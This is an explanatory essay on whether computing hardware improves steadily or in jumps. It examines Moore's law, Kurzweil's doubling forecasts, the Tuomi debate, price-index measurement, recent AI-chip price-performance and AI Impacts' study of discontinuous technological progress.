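# Does Computing Hardware Improve Steadily or in Jumps? How to Judge a Forecast Built on Doublings

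## The argument from doublings, stated in full

Computing hardware has grown cheaper and more powerful for over a century, and people usually describe its progress by how long computing power takes to double. Many forecasters use this rate to make the doubling argument. They estimate how much computing power a goal requires, such as matching a human brain, and calculate the year in which that much will be available. The argument's best-known premise is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. The American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil makes the most ambitious use of the argument, applying it to information technology as a whole.

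### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) contrasts linear growth, which repeatedly adds a constant, with exponential growth, which repeatedly multiplies by a constant. A quantity that starts at 1 and increases by 1 every year reaches 11 after ten years, while one that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024. After one year, however, both are at 2, and after two years they are at 3 and 4. Over a short period, an exponential curve looks much like a straight line, and Kurzweil says this is why even well-informed people assume the recent pace will continue.

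He illustrates the danger with a lake. Its owner sees lily pads covering less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. The pads double every few days. After six doublings half the water is still open, but the seventh, which completes a 128-fold increase, covers the whole lake before the owner gets back.

The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and it is constant only if growth is exponential. The easiest way to check is with a logarithmic chart, whose vertical axis runs 1, 2, 4, 8 (or 1, 10, 100) at equal intervals, so each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth makes a straight line on such a chart, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. An upward bend means the doubling time is shrinking. Large errors can look small on a logarithmic chart. If the axis spans sixteen doublings, a point that is wrong by a factor of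 two sits only a sixteenth of the chart's height from the line.

### What Moore claimed

In 1965 the integrated circuit, which combines many components on one piece of silicon, was a few years old, and many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and wire them up themselves. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, wanted to persuade them that the technology had a future. His claim was about cost as much as size. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and packaging. But a larger share of complex chips come out faulty, and beyond some point the waste outweighs the saving. The cost per component is therefore lowest at a particular number of components per chip, which changes over time. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had been rising by "roughly a factor of two per year", and he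 saw no reason this would not continue for at least ten years, which would take it to 65,000 by 1975.

This was a bold line to draw. The Computer History Museum counts just five data points behind it, and Moore himself did not expect much precision. Thirty years later Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, compared the forecast with the outcome. He had predicted a thousand-fold increase in a decade; the most complex device on his chart for 1975, a memory chip, had about 32,000 components. That is one doubling short, or a year late. (The check used the most complex chips on sale and the forecast concerned the cheapest per component, but Moore had reasoned that the two would never be far apart, because costs rise so steeply past the minimum.)

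Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 into factors that multiply together. Chips had become some 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of using previously idle space on the chip. The newest memory chips had almost no idle space left, so he thought cleverness could contribute perhaps another factor of four. After that, growth would have to come from bigger chips and finer lines alone, and Moore expected the rate to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

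The rate fell at once. Moore's calculation had correctly implied an immediate slowdown, but by his later account, he delayed it by five years in his forecast because he knew that Intel had denser memory chips of the same type nearly ready. Engineers then found that alpha particles from the packaging were corrupting stored data. Chips of this type proved especially sensitive, and the new ones never went on sale.

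People most often quote a third figure, a doubling every 18 months, which Moore disowned. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) traces it to a rough calculation by Dave House, then at Intel. The two-year figure fits at least one measure well. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* shows the average microprocessor going from 2,308 transistors in 1971 to 58.2 billion in 2021, doubling every 2.03 years on average. However, the researcher Ilkka Tuomi has disputed that the industry's record fits any of the usual versions of the law. By 1995 Moore was joking that the name had come to cover nearly anything in the semiconductor business that made a straight line on logarithmic paper.

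### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) replaced the count of components with price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. He also claimed that growth in price-performance was one instance of a general law that also governs memory, communications, DNA sequencing and, ultimately, every evolutionary process.

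Kurzweil proposes a feedback mechanism in which engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so progress speeds up further progress. In his model, computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to the stock of knowledge about building computers, W, and that stock grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds spending to the model. As computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, and if spending also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. He calls the result double exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Any single technique follows an S-curve (slow start, rapid rise, levelling off), but according to Kurzweil a new one takes over each time.

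The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. If it accumulated in proportion to only the square root of computing power, because each new improvement was harder to find than the last, the same equations, without the extra spending, would have V growing as the square of time. Each doubling would then take longer than the one before. So the model does not establish that growth must be exponential, and the evidence for that has to come from the data.

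Kurzweil compared 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. People still argue from his chart. An investor's 2023 post on steve.blog, *Moore's Law over 125 Years*, extended it and claimed a doubling every year for the previous 35 years. In his *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'*, Luke Muehlhauser objected that Kurzweil seemed to have cherry-picked his examples, since the book leaves out plenty of technologies that do not follow this pattern.

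For information technology itself, Kurzweil has better support than that objection might suggest. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested six measures of storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of them reaching back to the nineteenth century. It rejected a constant doubling time for all six and found that each doubling time had shrunk. But it could not identify the right curve. Kurzweil's double exponential, a pair of plain exponentials with one change of pace in between, and a curve that climbs towards infinity at a finite date all fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

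### Four premises

Kurzweil's 2001 essay also makes the doubling argument in its purest form. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2 × 10^16 calculations per second as the capacity of a human brain. The curve he fitted to his machines puts $1,000 worth of computing at about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000. The gap is a factor of 8 million, or about 23 doublings. At roughly one doubling a year, the brain's capacity would cost $1,000 around 2023, the date he gives.

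Written out, an argument of this kind has four premises:

1. The quantity has doubled steadily.
2. It will go on doubling at the same rate.
3. The goal needs a known level of it.
4. Reaching that level delivers the goal.

Each can fail while the other three hold. The past record may be less steady than it looks, since Kurzweil's doubling times range from one year to three. Or the record may be accurate but the future different, as in 1975, when a run of yearly doublings was about to end. Some trends cannot last. Moore pointed out in 1995 that if the semiconductor industry kept growing as it had, it would make up a tenth of world output by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the century.

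The estimate of how much computing is needed may also be wrong. Kurzweil multiplies three rough estimates to get his figure for the brain, and he acknowledges that others have arrived at higher and lower figures. Enough computing might also arrive on time without leading to human-level intelligence. Kurzweil calls the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for it, with the software still to be found, so by his own account 2023 was a date for the hardware alone.

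### A thousand-fold example

Suppose some task needs 1,000 times more computing per dollar than is available today. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so the task is ten doublings away. In 1965, Moore forecast an increase of the same size. Ten doublings take ten years at his original rate and twenty at his revised rate. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the factor needed. The table shows the range of doubling times that a forecaster might more plausibly consider now.

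| Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for ten doublings | Multiple reached after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 59% | 15 years | 1,024 |
| 2 years | 41% | 20 years | 181 |
| 30 months | 32% | 25 years | 64 |

If two forecasts differ by one year in their doubling time, their predicted dates differ by ten years. On the date predicted by the fastest of these forecasts, computing power under the slowest would be about 6 percent of what the task needs.

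Kurzweil argues that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the computing needed to match the brain would shift the date by relatively few years, and the arithmetic supports this. If a task turned out to need 10,000 times more computing instead of 1,000, that would add 3.3 doublings, or under seven years at a two-year doubling time. The delay stays this short only if the doublings continue. If they stopped after the eleventh, hardware would still reach the 1,000-fold increase on time, but it would never reach the 10,000-fold increase that the task needed.

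### Why straight lines have done worse

Someone who extends the recent past in a straight line makes a far bigger error than any in the table. With a two-year doubling time, computing per dollar goes from 1 unit to 2 in the first two years. A forecaster who expects one more unit every two years will conclude that a thousand-fold improvement is nearly 2,000 years away.

Kurzweil gives real, less crude examples of the same mistake. In the mid-1980s the internet had tens of thousands of nodes, and sceptics who saw only a few thousand more join each year doubted that it would ever become important. But the number was doubling yearly, so it was on track to reach tens of millions a decade later. Sceptics of the Human Genome Project made a similar mistake. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who has written on technology bubbles, writes in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that forecasts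 of new technology are generally far too optimistic, but he counts computers among the exceptions that people underestimated.

Somewhat more systematic evidence comes from *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), which checked 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. Fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century, but the forecasts about computers and communication stood out for their accuracy. One list by two authors can't settle much, but the result is consistent with computing being unusually predictable. Forecasts that the doublings were about to end also have a poor record. Moore recalled that he and others had once doubted whether conventional optics could produce chip features smaller than one micron, and by the time he said so, the industry was making features well below that size.

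None of this favours one doubling time over another. Enthusiasts also tend to make a mistake of their own, which is to expect the results of exponential growth too soon. Kurzweil describes investors who discover that a trend is exponential and then expect everything at once, as they did with internet shares between 1997 and 2000. By his account, internet use grew smoothly through both the boom and the crash, and only share prices swung wildly.

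### Smooth hardware and smooth results

People arguing about whether progress in computing is smooth often confuse steady improvement in the hardware with steady improvement in what people do with it. The two can differ greatly, as they did in chess. Kurzweil recalls that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, was scornful of computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. Kurzweil attributes the defeat to computing power that doubled every year, with no sudden leap in the hardware. But anyone who tracked only whether a machine could beat the champion would have seen no change for years, until a single match settled the question.

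The same hardware curve can lead to gradual or sudden progress on a task that needs a thousand-fold increase in computing per dollar. With a two-year doubling time, computing per dollar reaches half the required level in year 18. If the task is to render a film, the studio can already do it then for twice its budget, and the cost has been falling toward that budget all along. If the task is to break a cipher on a fixed budget before the key changes at midnight, half the required speed may be useless, and the codebreakers go from failing every night to succeeding every night around year 20.

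## Choosing a measure and checking that it doubled

Whether computing has doubled steadily depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research institute that follows the industry, gives three doubling times for the computing behind AI. Performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter doubles every nine months, and the computing used to train the leading language models doubles every 5.2 months.

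The figures differ so much because the two faster ones include growth in spending. Training computation grows fivefold a year while training costs grow three and a half times, so the computation each dollar buys grows by about 43 percent a year. At the fastest rate, a thousandfold increase in computing takes a little over four years, but the bill grows more than 200 times larger. On a fixed budget, the same increase takes about 17 years. Price-performance is therefore the measure to use for a goal with a fixed budget, and the faster rates apply only while spending keeps growing.

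### Transistors on a chip

Intel counts 2,250 transistors in its first microprocessor, released in 1971, and 42 million in the Pentium 4, released in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or one about every two years. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) used these figures to show how badly the popular 18-month version of the law fits. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 nearly 1.5 billion transistors.

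He also found that the pace varied a great deal along the way. Transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family arrived, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. By 1997 a line that doubled every two years from 1971 stood about two and a half times above the actual count, and three years later Intel had nearly caught up with it. (Tuomi fitted his trends to every model on Intel's list, and the Pentium II alone came in 18 variations, so late variants with unchanged counts probably make the slow stretches look slower than they were.)

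Much of the catching up was memory. A processor uses a small store of fast memory, called a cache, and in the late 1990s Intel began putting more of it on the same piece of silicon as the processor. Memory packs transistors far more densely than the rest of a processor does. Intel's 300 MHz Celeron had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a version introduced a couple of months later had 19 million because Intel had added cache. This multiplied the transistor count by about two and a half without making the processor two and a half times as powerful.

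### What a computer costs

Few people want transistors for their own sake, so most forecasts depend on price. To measure it, Tuomi relied on economists' price indexes, which have to account for changes in the product. Prices alone would suggest no progress, since the median desktop computer sold in the United States roughly doubled in price between 1976 and 1990 and was back near its 1978 price by 1999.

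Economists correct for quality in two main ways. A matched-model index follows the price of one configuration while it stays on sale. A hedonic index estimates what buyers pay for each feature, such as extra memory or a faster processor, and uses those estimates to work out what a computer of constant quality would have cost. Cole and colleagues, whose 1986 results Tuomi cites, applied both methods to computer processors between 1972 and 1984. Prices fell 8.5 percent a year by the matched-model method and 19.2 percent by the hedonic one. Over twelve years, the first rate reduces the price to about a third of its starting level and the second to about a thirteenth.

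For desktop computers, Tuomi used estimates by Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000). Quality-adjusted prices fell about 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, 34 percent a year from 1989 to 1994, and 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999. He converted these rates into halving times of about 50, 28 and 24 months, and concluded that the price of computing had not been halving every 18 months.

But the conversion is wrong, because 50 months is the time a quantity rising by 18 percent a year takes to double. A price falling by 18 percent a year halves in 42 months, and the two later rates give halving times of 20 and 16 months. On these figures, desktop computers in the late 1990s improved faster than the 18-month claim that Tuomi was trying to refute.

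A rival estimate does support him. Pakes (2002) put the fall in PC prices between 1995 and 2000 at about 17 percent a year, which means a halving every 45 months. So economists studying much the same machines in much the same years got halving times that differ by nearly a factor of three. Tuomi's broader complaint, that nobody really knew how to measure the quality-adjusted price of a computer, holds up better than his halving times do.

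### What Tuomi and Kurzweil meant by "exponential"

Kurzweil answered Tuomi by comparing two computers he had used. One, at MIT in 1967, ran at 0.25 million instructions per second (MIPS) and cost several million dollars. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran at 1,000 MIPS. Kurzweil wrote that if Tuomi were right, neither machine had ever existed, and he accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology was "flat (i.e., linear)".

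If "several million" means four million, the newer machine gave about 8 million times more computing per dollar. That is 23 doublings in about 35 years, or one roughly every 18 months. This rules out linear growth, but it can't show that growth was steady, because an exponential curve can be drawn through any two points on a rising series.

Tuomi had never called the growth linear. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), concluded that Tuomi and Kurzweil were using the word "exponential" differently. Tuomi meant growth at a constant rate, like money in a bank account at fixed interest, where the current balance and the rate determine every future balance. A series that doubles in 22 months, then 33, then 54 is not exponential in this sense, however much it has grown. Kurzweil used the word more loosely, for growth that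 keeps multiplying at roughly some pace. His own chart doesn't meet Tuomi's definition either, because its doubling time shrinks from three years to one.

That diagnosis explains why Kurzweil and Tuomi talked past each other about the shape of the curve. Their disagreement about its speed was factual, and much of it came from their data. Kurzweil used individual machines from across a century, while Tuomi used Intel's product lists and indexes of what ordinary buyers paid. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources behind a later Kurzweil chart or establish whether he had adjusted it for inflation, so as a check they assembled their own series of MIPS per inflation-adjusted dollar. That series was still growing exponentially when they wrote.

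### Memory and disks

Improvement in other parts of the computer had slowed by then. For two decades, the capacity of DRAM chips, the main memory in most computers, quadrupled every three years, according to a textbook by Hennessy and Patterson that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote. From 1998 capacity doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. DRAM capacity per dollar grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed too. SRAM, the faster and more expensive memory in caches, became cheaper very quickly between 1980 and 1990 and more slowly after that.

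An index by Grimm (1998), which Tuomi cites, shows the decline in memory prices slowing much earlier. Prices fell 41 percent a year in the late 1970s but only about 19 percent a year between 1986 and 1996. According to the textbook, each new generation of chips still arrived on schedule in those ten years, with four times the capacity of the one before. A forecaster who tracked capacity per chip would have missed the slowdown, even though prices took more than twice as long to halve as before.

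Disk prices had an even steadier record. The cost of a gigabyte on a hard drive had been falling exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand destroyed several drive factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and were still comparatively flat when Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote in 2014. Companies that had set their own prices expecting storage to keep getting cheaper, such as the online backup firm Backblaze, got into trouble. Physics had ended the exponential growth of clock speed around 2004, but bad weather was enough to end the trend in disk prices because it hit a country where the factories were concentrated.

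The table compares these series with the current one for AI chips. The halving times for desktop computers and memory chips follow from the yearly price falls that Tuomi cites.

| Measure | Period | Time to double (or for price to halve) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on Intel microprocessors | 1971–2000 | 2 years overall, 22 to 54 months in shorter stretches | Tuomi |
| Price of a desktop computer, adjusted for quality | 1976–1989 | 42 months | Tuomi |
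| | 1994–1999 | 16 months | Tuomi |
| Price of memory chips | 1974–1979 | 16 months | Tuomi |
| | 1986–1996 | 40 months | Tuomi |
| DRAM capacity per chip | Two decades to 1998 | 18 months | Rieber and Muehlhauser |
| | 2006–2010 | 4 years | Rieber and Muehlhauser |
| Disk capacity per dollar | About 30 years to 2011 | Steady doubling | Rieber and Muehlhauser |
| | Late 2011–2014 | A fall, then roughly flat | Rieber and Muehlhauser |
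| AI chip performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

### Six series over a longer span

Over a century or more, the departure from a constant doubling time goes the other way. The six measures that Nagy and colleagues tested in 2011 were storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, together with a version of each per dollar. An earlier team, Koh and Magee, had gathered the data and fitted straight lines on a logarithmic scale. Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a family of curves that includes the straight line as one member:

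y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is the date, α sets the level, β sets the speed, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ means growth is slower than exponential, so each doubling takes longer than the last, while a negative λ means growth is faster than exponential. They also allowed for neighbouring points tending to fall on the same side of the trend. Simple line-fitting ignores this, which can make a result look more certain than it is.

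Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential because λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series. In this family of curves, the doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years each year. If λ were −0.1, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days a year, and a doubling time of three years would reach zero after 43 years. Performance would then be infinite. They point out that this is physically impossible, so such growth has to break down before that date. Their estimates of the date were also too uncertain to mean much.

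Two exponentials joined at one change of rate did slightly better than this formula in five cases out of six, on a standard score that penalises extra parameters. Nagy and colleagues still distrusted that model, asking how anyone who lets the trend change once can know it won't change again.

Their result supports both Tuomi's claim that growth had not kept to one rate and Kurzweil's claim that it had sped up over the long run. A doubling time averaged over the whole twentieth century is therefore too long to describe the end of it. The recent rate is a better starting point for a forecast, but it may not last. For example, the data on storage technologies that Koh and Magee published in 2006 included magnetic disks, and five years later disk prices were rising.

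### AI chips since 2023

Much current forecasting concerns the chips that train and run AI systems. Epoch AI adds up the computing performance of the chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. That growth rate gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, and the interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

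The growth was uneven. It ran at 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and its close relatives. Then Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over, and the average roughly doubled in a year. Three years with one big change of product are weak evidence for a trend, but a longer comparison gives much the same pace. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times what Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so it gives about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over the roughly nine years between them, that is also a doubling about every 1.7 years.

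The average depends on who is buying as well as on what engineers can make. In early 2025 about a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The H20 offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, so its sales pulled the average down.

### Gains from less precise numbers

Some of the advertised progress in AI chips comes from less precise arithmetic. A number stored in 32 bits has about seven decimal digits of precision. AI training typically works with fewer bits, and chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers.

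Suppose a chip does 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its successor, at the same price, does the same but adds an 8-bit mode that runs at 200 trillion. Price-performance hasn't changed for work that needs 16 bits, but a buyer who compares only the highest figure on each specification sheet will conclude that it has doubled.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) removes this effect by holding the format fixed, charting 32-bit performance for the graphics chips used for most AI training. Epoch AI instead weights each operation by its length, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits. Both modes of the imaginary chip then score 1,600 trillion, and the successor shows no improvement. Epoch's 49 percent therefore leaves out any gain that comes purely from halving the bits and doubling the operations.

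For AI, both corrections can go too far. A model that works just as well in 8 bits gets twice the useful computing from the faster mode. A chip designer who concentrates on short formats may also let 32-bit performance stagnate, so a fixed-format chart would show less improvement than users experience. A forecaster of AI therefore has reason to add back the gain from shorter formats. But that gain is limited, because five halvings reduce a 32-bit number to a single bit, which can't be shortened further.

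### Units, inflation, products and dates

The unit should measure what matters for the goal, and many familiar units don't. Tuomi notes that Intel's 8088, the processor in early PCs, took an average of 12 clock cycles to carry out one instruction, while processors of his own day could carry out three or more per cycle. Clock speed doesn't reflect that 36-fold gain. MIPS does, but it gives an instruction that handles one bit the same weight as one that handles a thousand. Standard test programs come closer to real use until manufacturers tune their software to them, which is partly why an industry body revised its test suite in 1992. The AI chip figures have a similar weakness because they use theoretical peak speeds, and real workloads can run well below those when memory or the connections between chips can't keep up. The figures also include only the purchase price, not electricity or cooling.

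Adjusting for inflation makes little difference over a few years. Without the adjustment, Epoch AI's 49 percent falls to 45 percent, and ten doublings take a little over a year longer. The adjustment can matter much more over several decades of rising prices. The choice of index also affects what the result means. Our World in Data uses American consumer prices, which reflect what else the money could have bought rather than the cost of chips.

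The best product can be years ahead of the average one. Tuomi reports that when Moore plotted Intel's 1977 and 1978 chips against his curve for the most complex chip possible, most fell below it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Moore later used an average instead. In *Moore's Law at Forty* (2006), he divided the semiconductor industry's revenue by the number of transistors it made to get an average price of about a ten-millionth of a dollar per transistor. Among AI chips, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average purchase at the end of 2025, a lead of more than two years at the current pace. Part of that lead arises because Epoch uses procurement cost for Google's chips and the full selling price for Nvidia's.

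A series made up only of record-holders also can never go down. Nagy and colleagues used such series because their data had gaps and the records were the part they could define clearly. In such a chart, the rise in disk prices after the Thai floods would appear as a stretch with no new points.

Dates need the same care. The 16-kilobit DRAM chip went on sale in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that dating it by volume shipped would perhaps place it in 1983. A chart that dates old chips by their peak sales and new ones by their launch will overstate the pace of progress. The choice of start and end dates can matter even more. AI chips' performance per dollar grew 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, and at that rate a thousand-fold gain would take about 119 years. At the pace of the following year and a half, it would take about ten years, and at the average pace for the whole period, about 17.

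## Testing a record for jumps

AI chips gained little performance per dollar for a year and a half, and then the average roughly doubled in a year. Whether that was a jump depends on how fast they had been improving before. A jump is a departure from a past trend, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Measuring jumps in years suits the doubling argument because a ten-year jump brings the predicted date forward by ten years if the old rate then resumes.

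AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has searched for jumps in records as varied as building heights and chess program ratings. Its results are the best available guide to how often technologies jump, but the group sought out examples of jumps and so found more than a random search would have.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers calculate the size of the jump at each new point in a record. They decide what the trend had been up to the previous point, divide the new gain by the trend's yearly progress, and subtract the years that actually passed. In their example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took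 five years, so the jump is 95 years.

On an exponential trend, the calculation counts doublings instead of units:

jump in years = doubling time × log₂(new level ÷ old level) − years since the last point

A sudden 32-fold gain is five doublings. That equals ten years of progress if the measure had been doubling every two years, or 100 years if it had been doubling every 20. The table shows how large a sudden gain must be to count as a jump.

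| Earlier doubling time | Gain needed for a 10-year jump | Gain needed for a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 32-fold | About a quadrillion-fold |
| 20 years | 41 percent | 32-fold |
| 100 years | 7 percent | 2-fold |

Fast-improving fields therefore seldom register large jumps. Computing has never had a 100-year jump, but this means very little. At a two-year doubling time, such a jump would be a quadrillion-fold gain, which no invention could plausibly deliver overnight. Even the ten-year threshold is high. A sudden tenfold improvement would equal only 6.6 years of progress and would not qualify, yet it would provide a third of the doublings needed for a task that requires a thousand-fold gain.

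The best-documented hardware series contains no jump near that size. Even if Intel had closed its 1997 gap with the two-year doubling line in one step, the jump would have equaled about two and a half years of progress.

AI Impacts counts only progress ahead of the trend as a jump. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, the jump is zero, because the method subtracts the hundred years that passed from the hundred years of progress. A record without jumps is therefore evidence that the goal won't arrive surprisingly early, but not evidence about delays like the one in disk prices after the Thai floods.

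Many old records are so sparse or erratic that a new point can land far from the trend without being remarkable. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019), for example, Columbus's second voyage counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, probably because his crew had learned from the first voyage and now knew where they were going. To exclude such cases, a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did "robust".

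### What AI Impacts found

AI Impacts (2015), a results page updated until 2021, covers 38 measures of progress. Twenty of the measures had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress. There were 88 such jumps in all, 39 of them over a century, but only 20 of the 88 were robust, including 14 of over a century.

A single event can cause jumps in several measures. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) traces the 14 largest robust jumps to ten events. Another five events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years.

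| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 100 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
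| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

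Some of these jumps depend heavily on the choice of measure. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than TNT by weight, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away, fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous known record was about one mile. Its shells were small and its aim was poor, and Grace suggests that engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to.

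Of the 88 jumps AI Impacts found across 38 measures, 73 were in the 16 measures of product features, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. Six measures tracked how well a product did its main job. These had two jumps, neither larger than a century of progress at the previous rate. The price-performance of computers resembles the measures that weigh benefits against costs. AI Impacts found no jumps in those, but it had only three of them, and good data was hard to find.

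### Chess, image recognition and telecommunications

AI Impacts also checked several developments that people remember as breakthroughs and found no jump. For example, the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best chess program show no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The ratings rose so steadily that the one in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out.

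AlexNet, a neural network often credited with starting the current AI boom, greatly improved the accuracy of image labelling in the ImageNet contest. Grace puts it only a few years ahead of the trend. This is much weaker evidence than the chess result, because the trend before AlexNet consisted of two years of contest results, which is too short a record to project ten years ahead with confidence.

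In telecommunications, the amount of information a system could carry multiplied by the distance it could send it grew smoothly, as did the total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic. But when AI Impacts measured the speed of a short message, it found two of the largest jumps on the list. Particle accelerators also improved smoothly, and penicillin caused no abrupt change in American deaths from syphilis.

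### How often to expect a jump

Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32 percent, had a robust jump of over a century's progress at some point. AI Impacts treats this frequency as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because it chose measures partly for seeming likely to jump. It collected around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Discover reported that it also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

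Each measure also covers a long period, often several centuries. Grace found an average of one large robust jump per thousand years of record. At that rate, the chance of such a jump during a 20-year forecast would be about 2 percent. This is only a rough guide. Most of the jumps came after 1800, a period with better data and faster technological change, and the selection of cases pushes the estimate up.

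Large robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all progress in the average measure, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. They matter more than their rarity suggests, but most progress came from something else, even in records chosen because they looked jumpy.

The rate of progress after a jump can matter more than the jump itself. By Grace's quick count, 15 measures had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the warmest known temperature of superconduction had been rising by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 a year. A further 100 degrees would have taken about 244 years at the old rate and about 18 at the new one. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore consider that the rate may have changed too, though the new rate doesn't always last. Five Egyptian pyramids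 raised the height record from 13 metres to 146.5 in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

### How the assumed trend changes the count

The size of a jump depends on the curve that the researcher extends. Suppose a measure doubles every 20 years, going from 1 to 2 to 4 over 40 years, and then reaches 128 one year later. On an exponential trend, the five doublings from 4 to 128 would take 100 years, so the jump is 99 years. On a straight line, the measure gained three units in the first 40 years, so gaining the next 124 would take about 1,653 years and the jump is about 1,650 years.

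AI Impacts leans towards an exponential when the shape is unclear, and generally uses a straight line when the record doesn't curve upwards. Its researchers also have to decide how far back the trend goes. They keep the old trend after one surprisingly fast advance, but usually start a new, faster one after two in a row. The land speed record had no jump of more than ten years when they fitted one straight line to all of it, but had four, of 12 to 25 years, when they divided it into several lines. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164.

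The same problem affects AI chips. At the slow pace that lasted until mid-2024, their performance per dollar would have taken 12 years to double. The doubling that followed was a jump of about 11 years when measured against that pace, large enough to count in the study, but about eight months when measured against the longer-run doubling time of 1.7 years. The longer-run comparison is more credible because the slow period fell between two chip generations.

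For ships, testing against a third kind of curve greatly changes the result. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876. But the warship record is closer to a hyperbola, which climbs towards infinity at a finite date, in this case the late 1860s. There are no jumps of that size against a hyperbola, and the jump made by the passenger ship Great Eastern shrinks from 400 years to 11 or 13.

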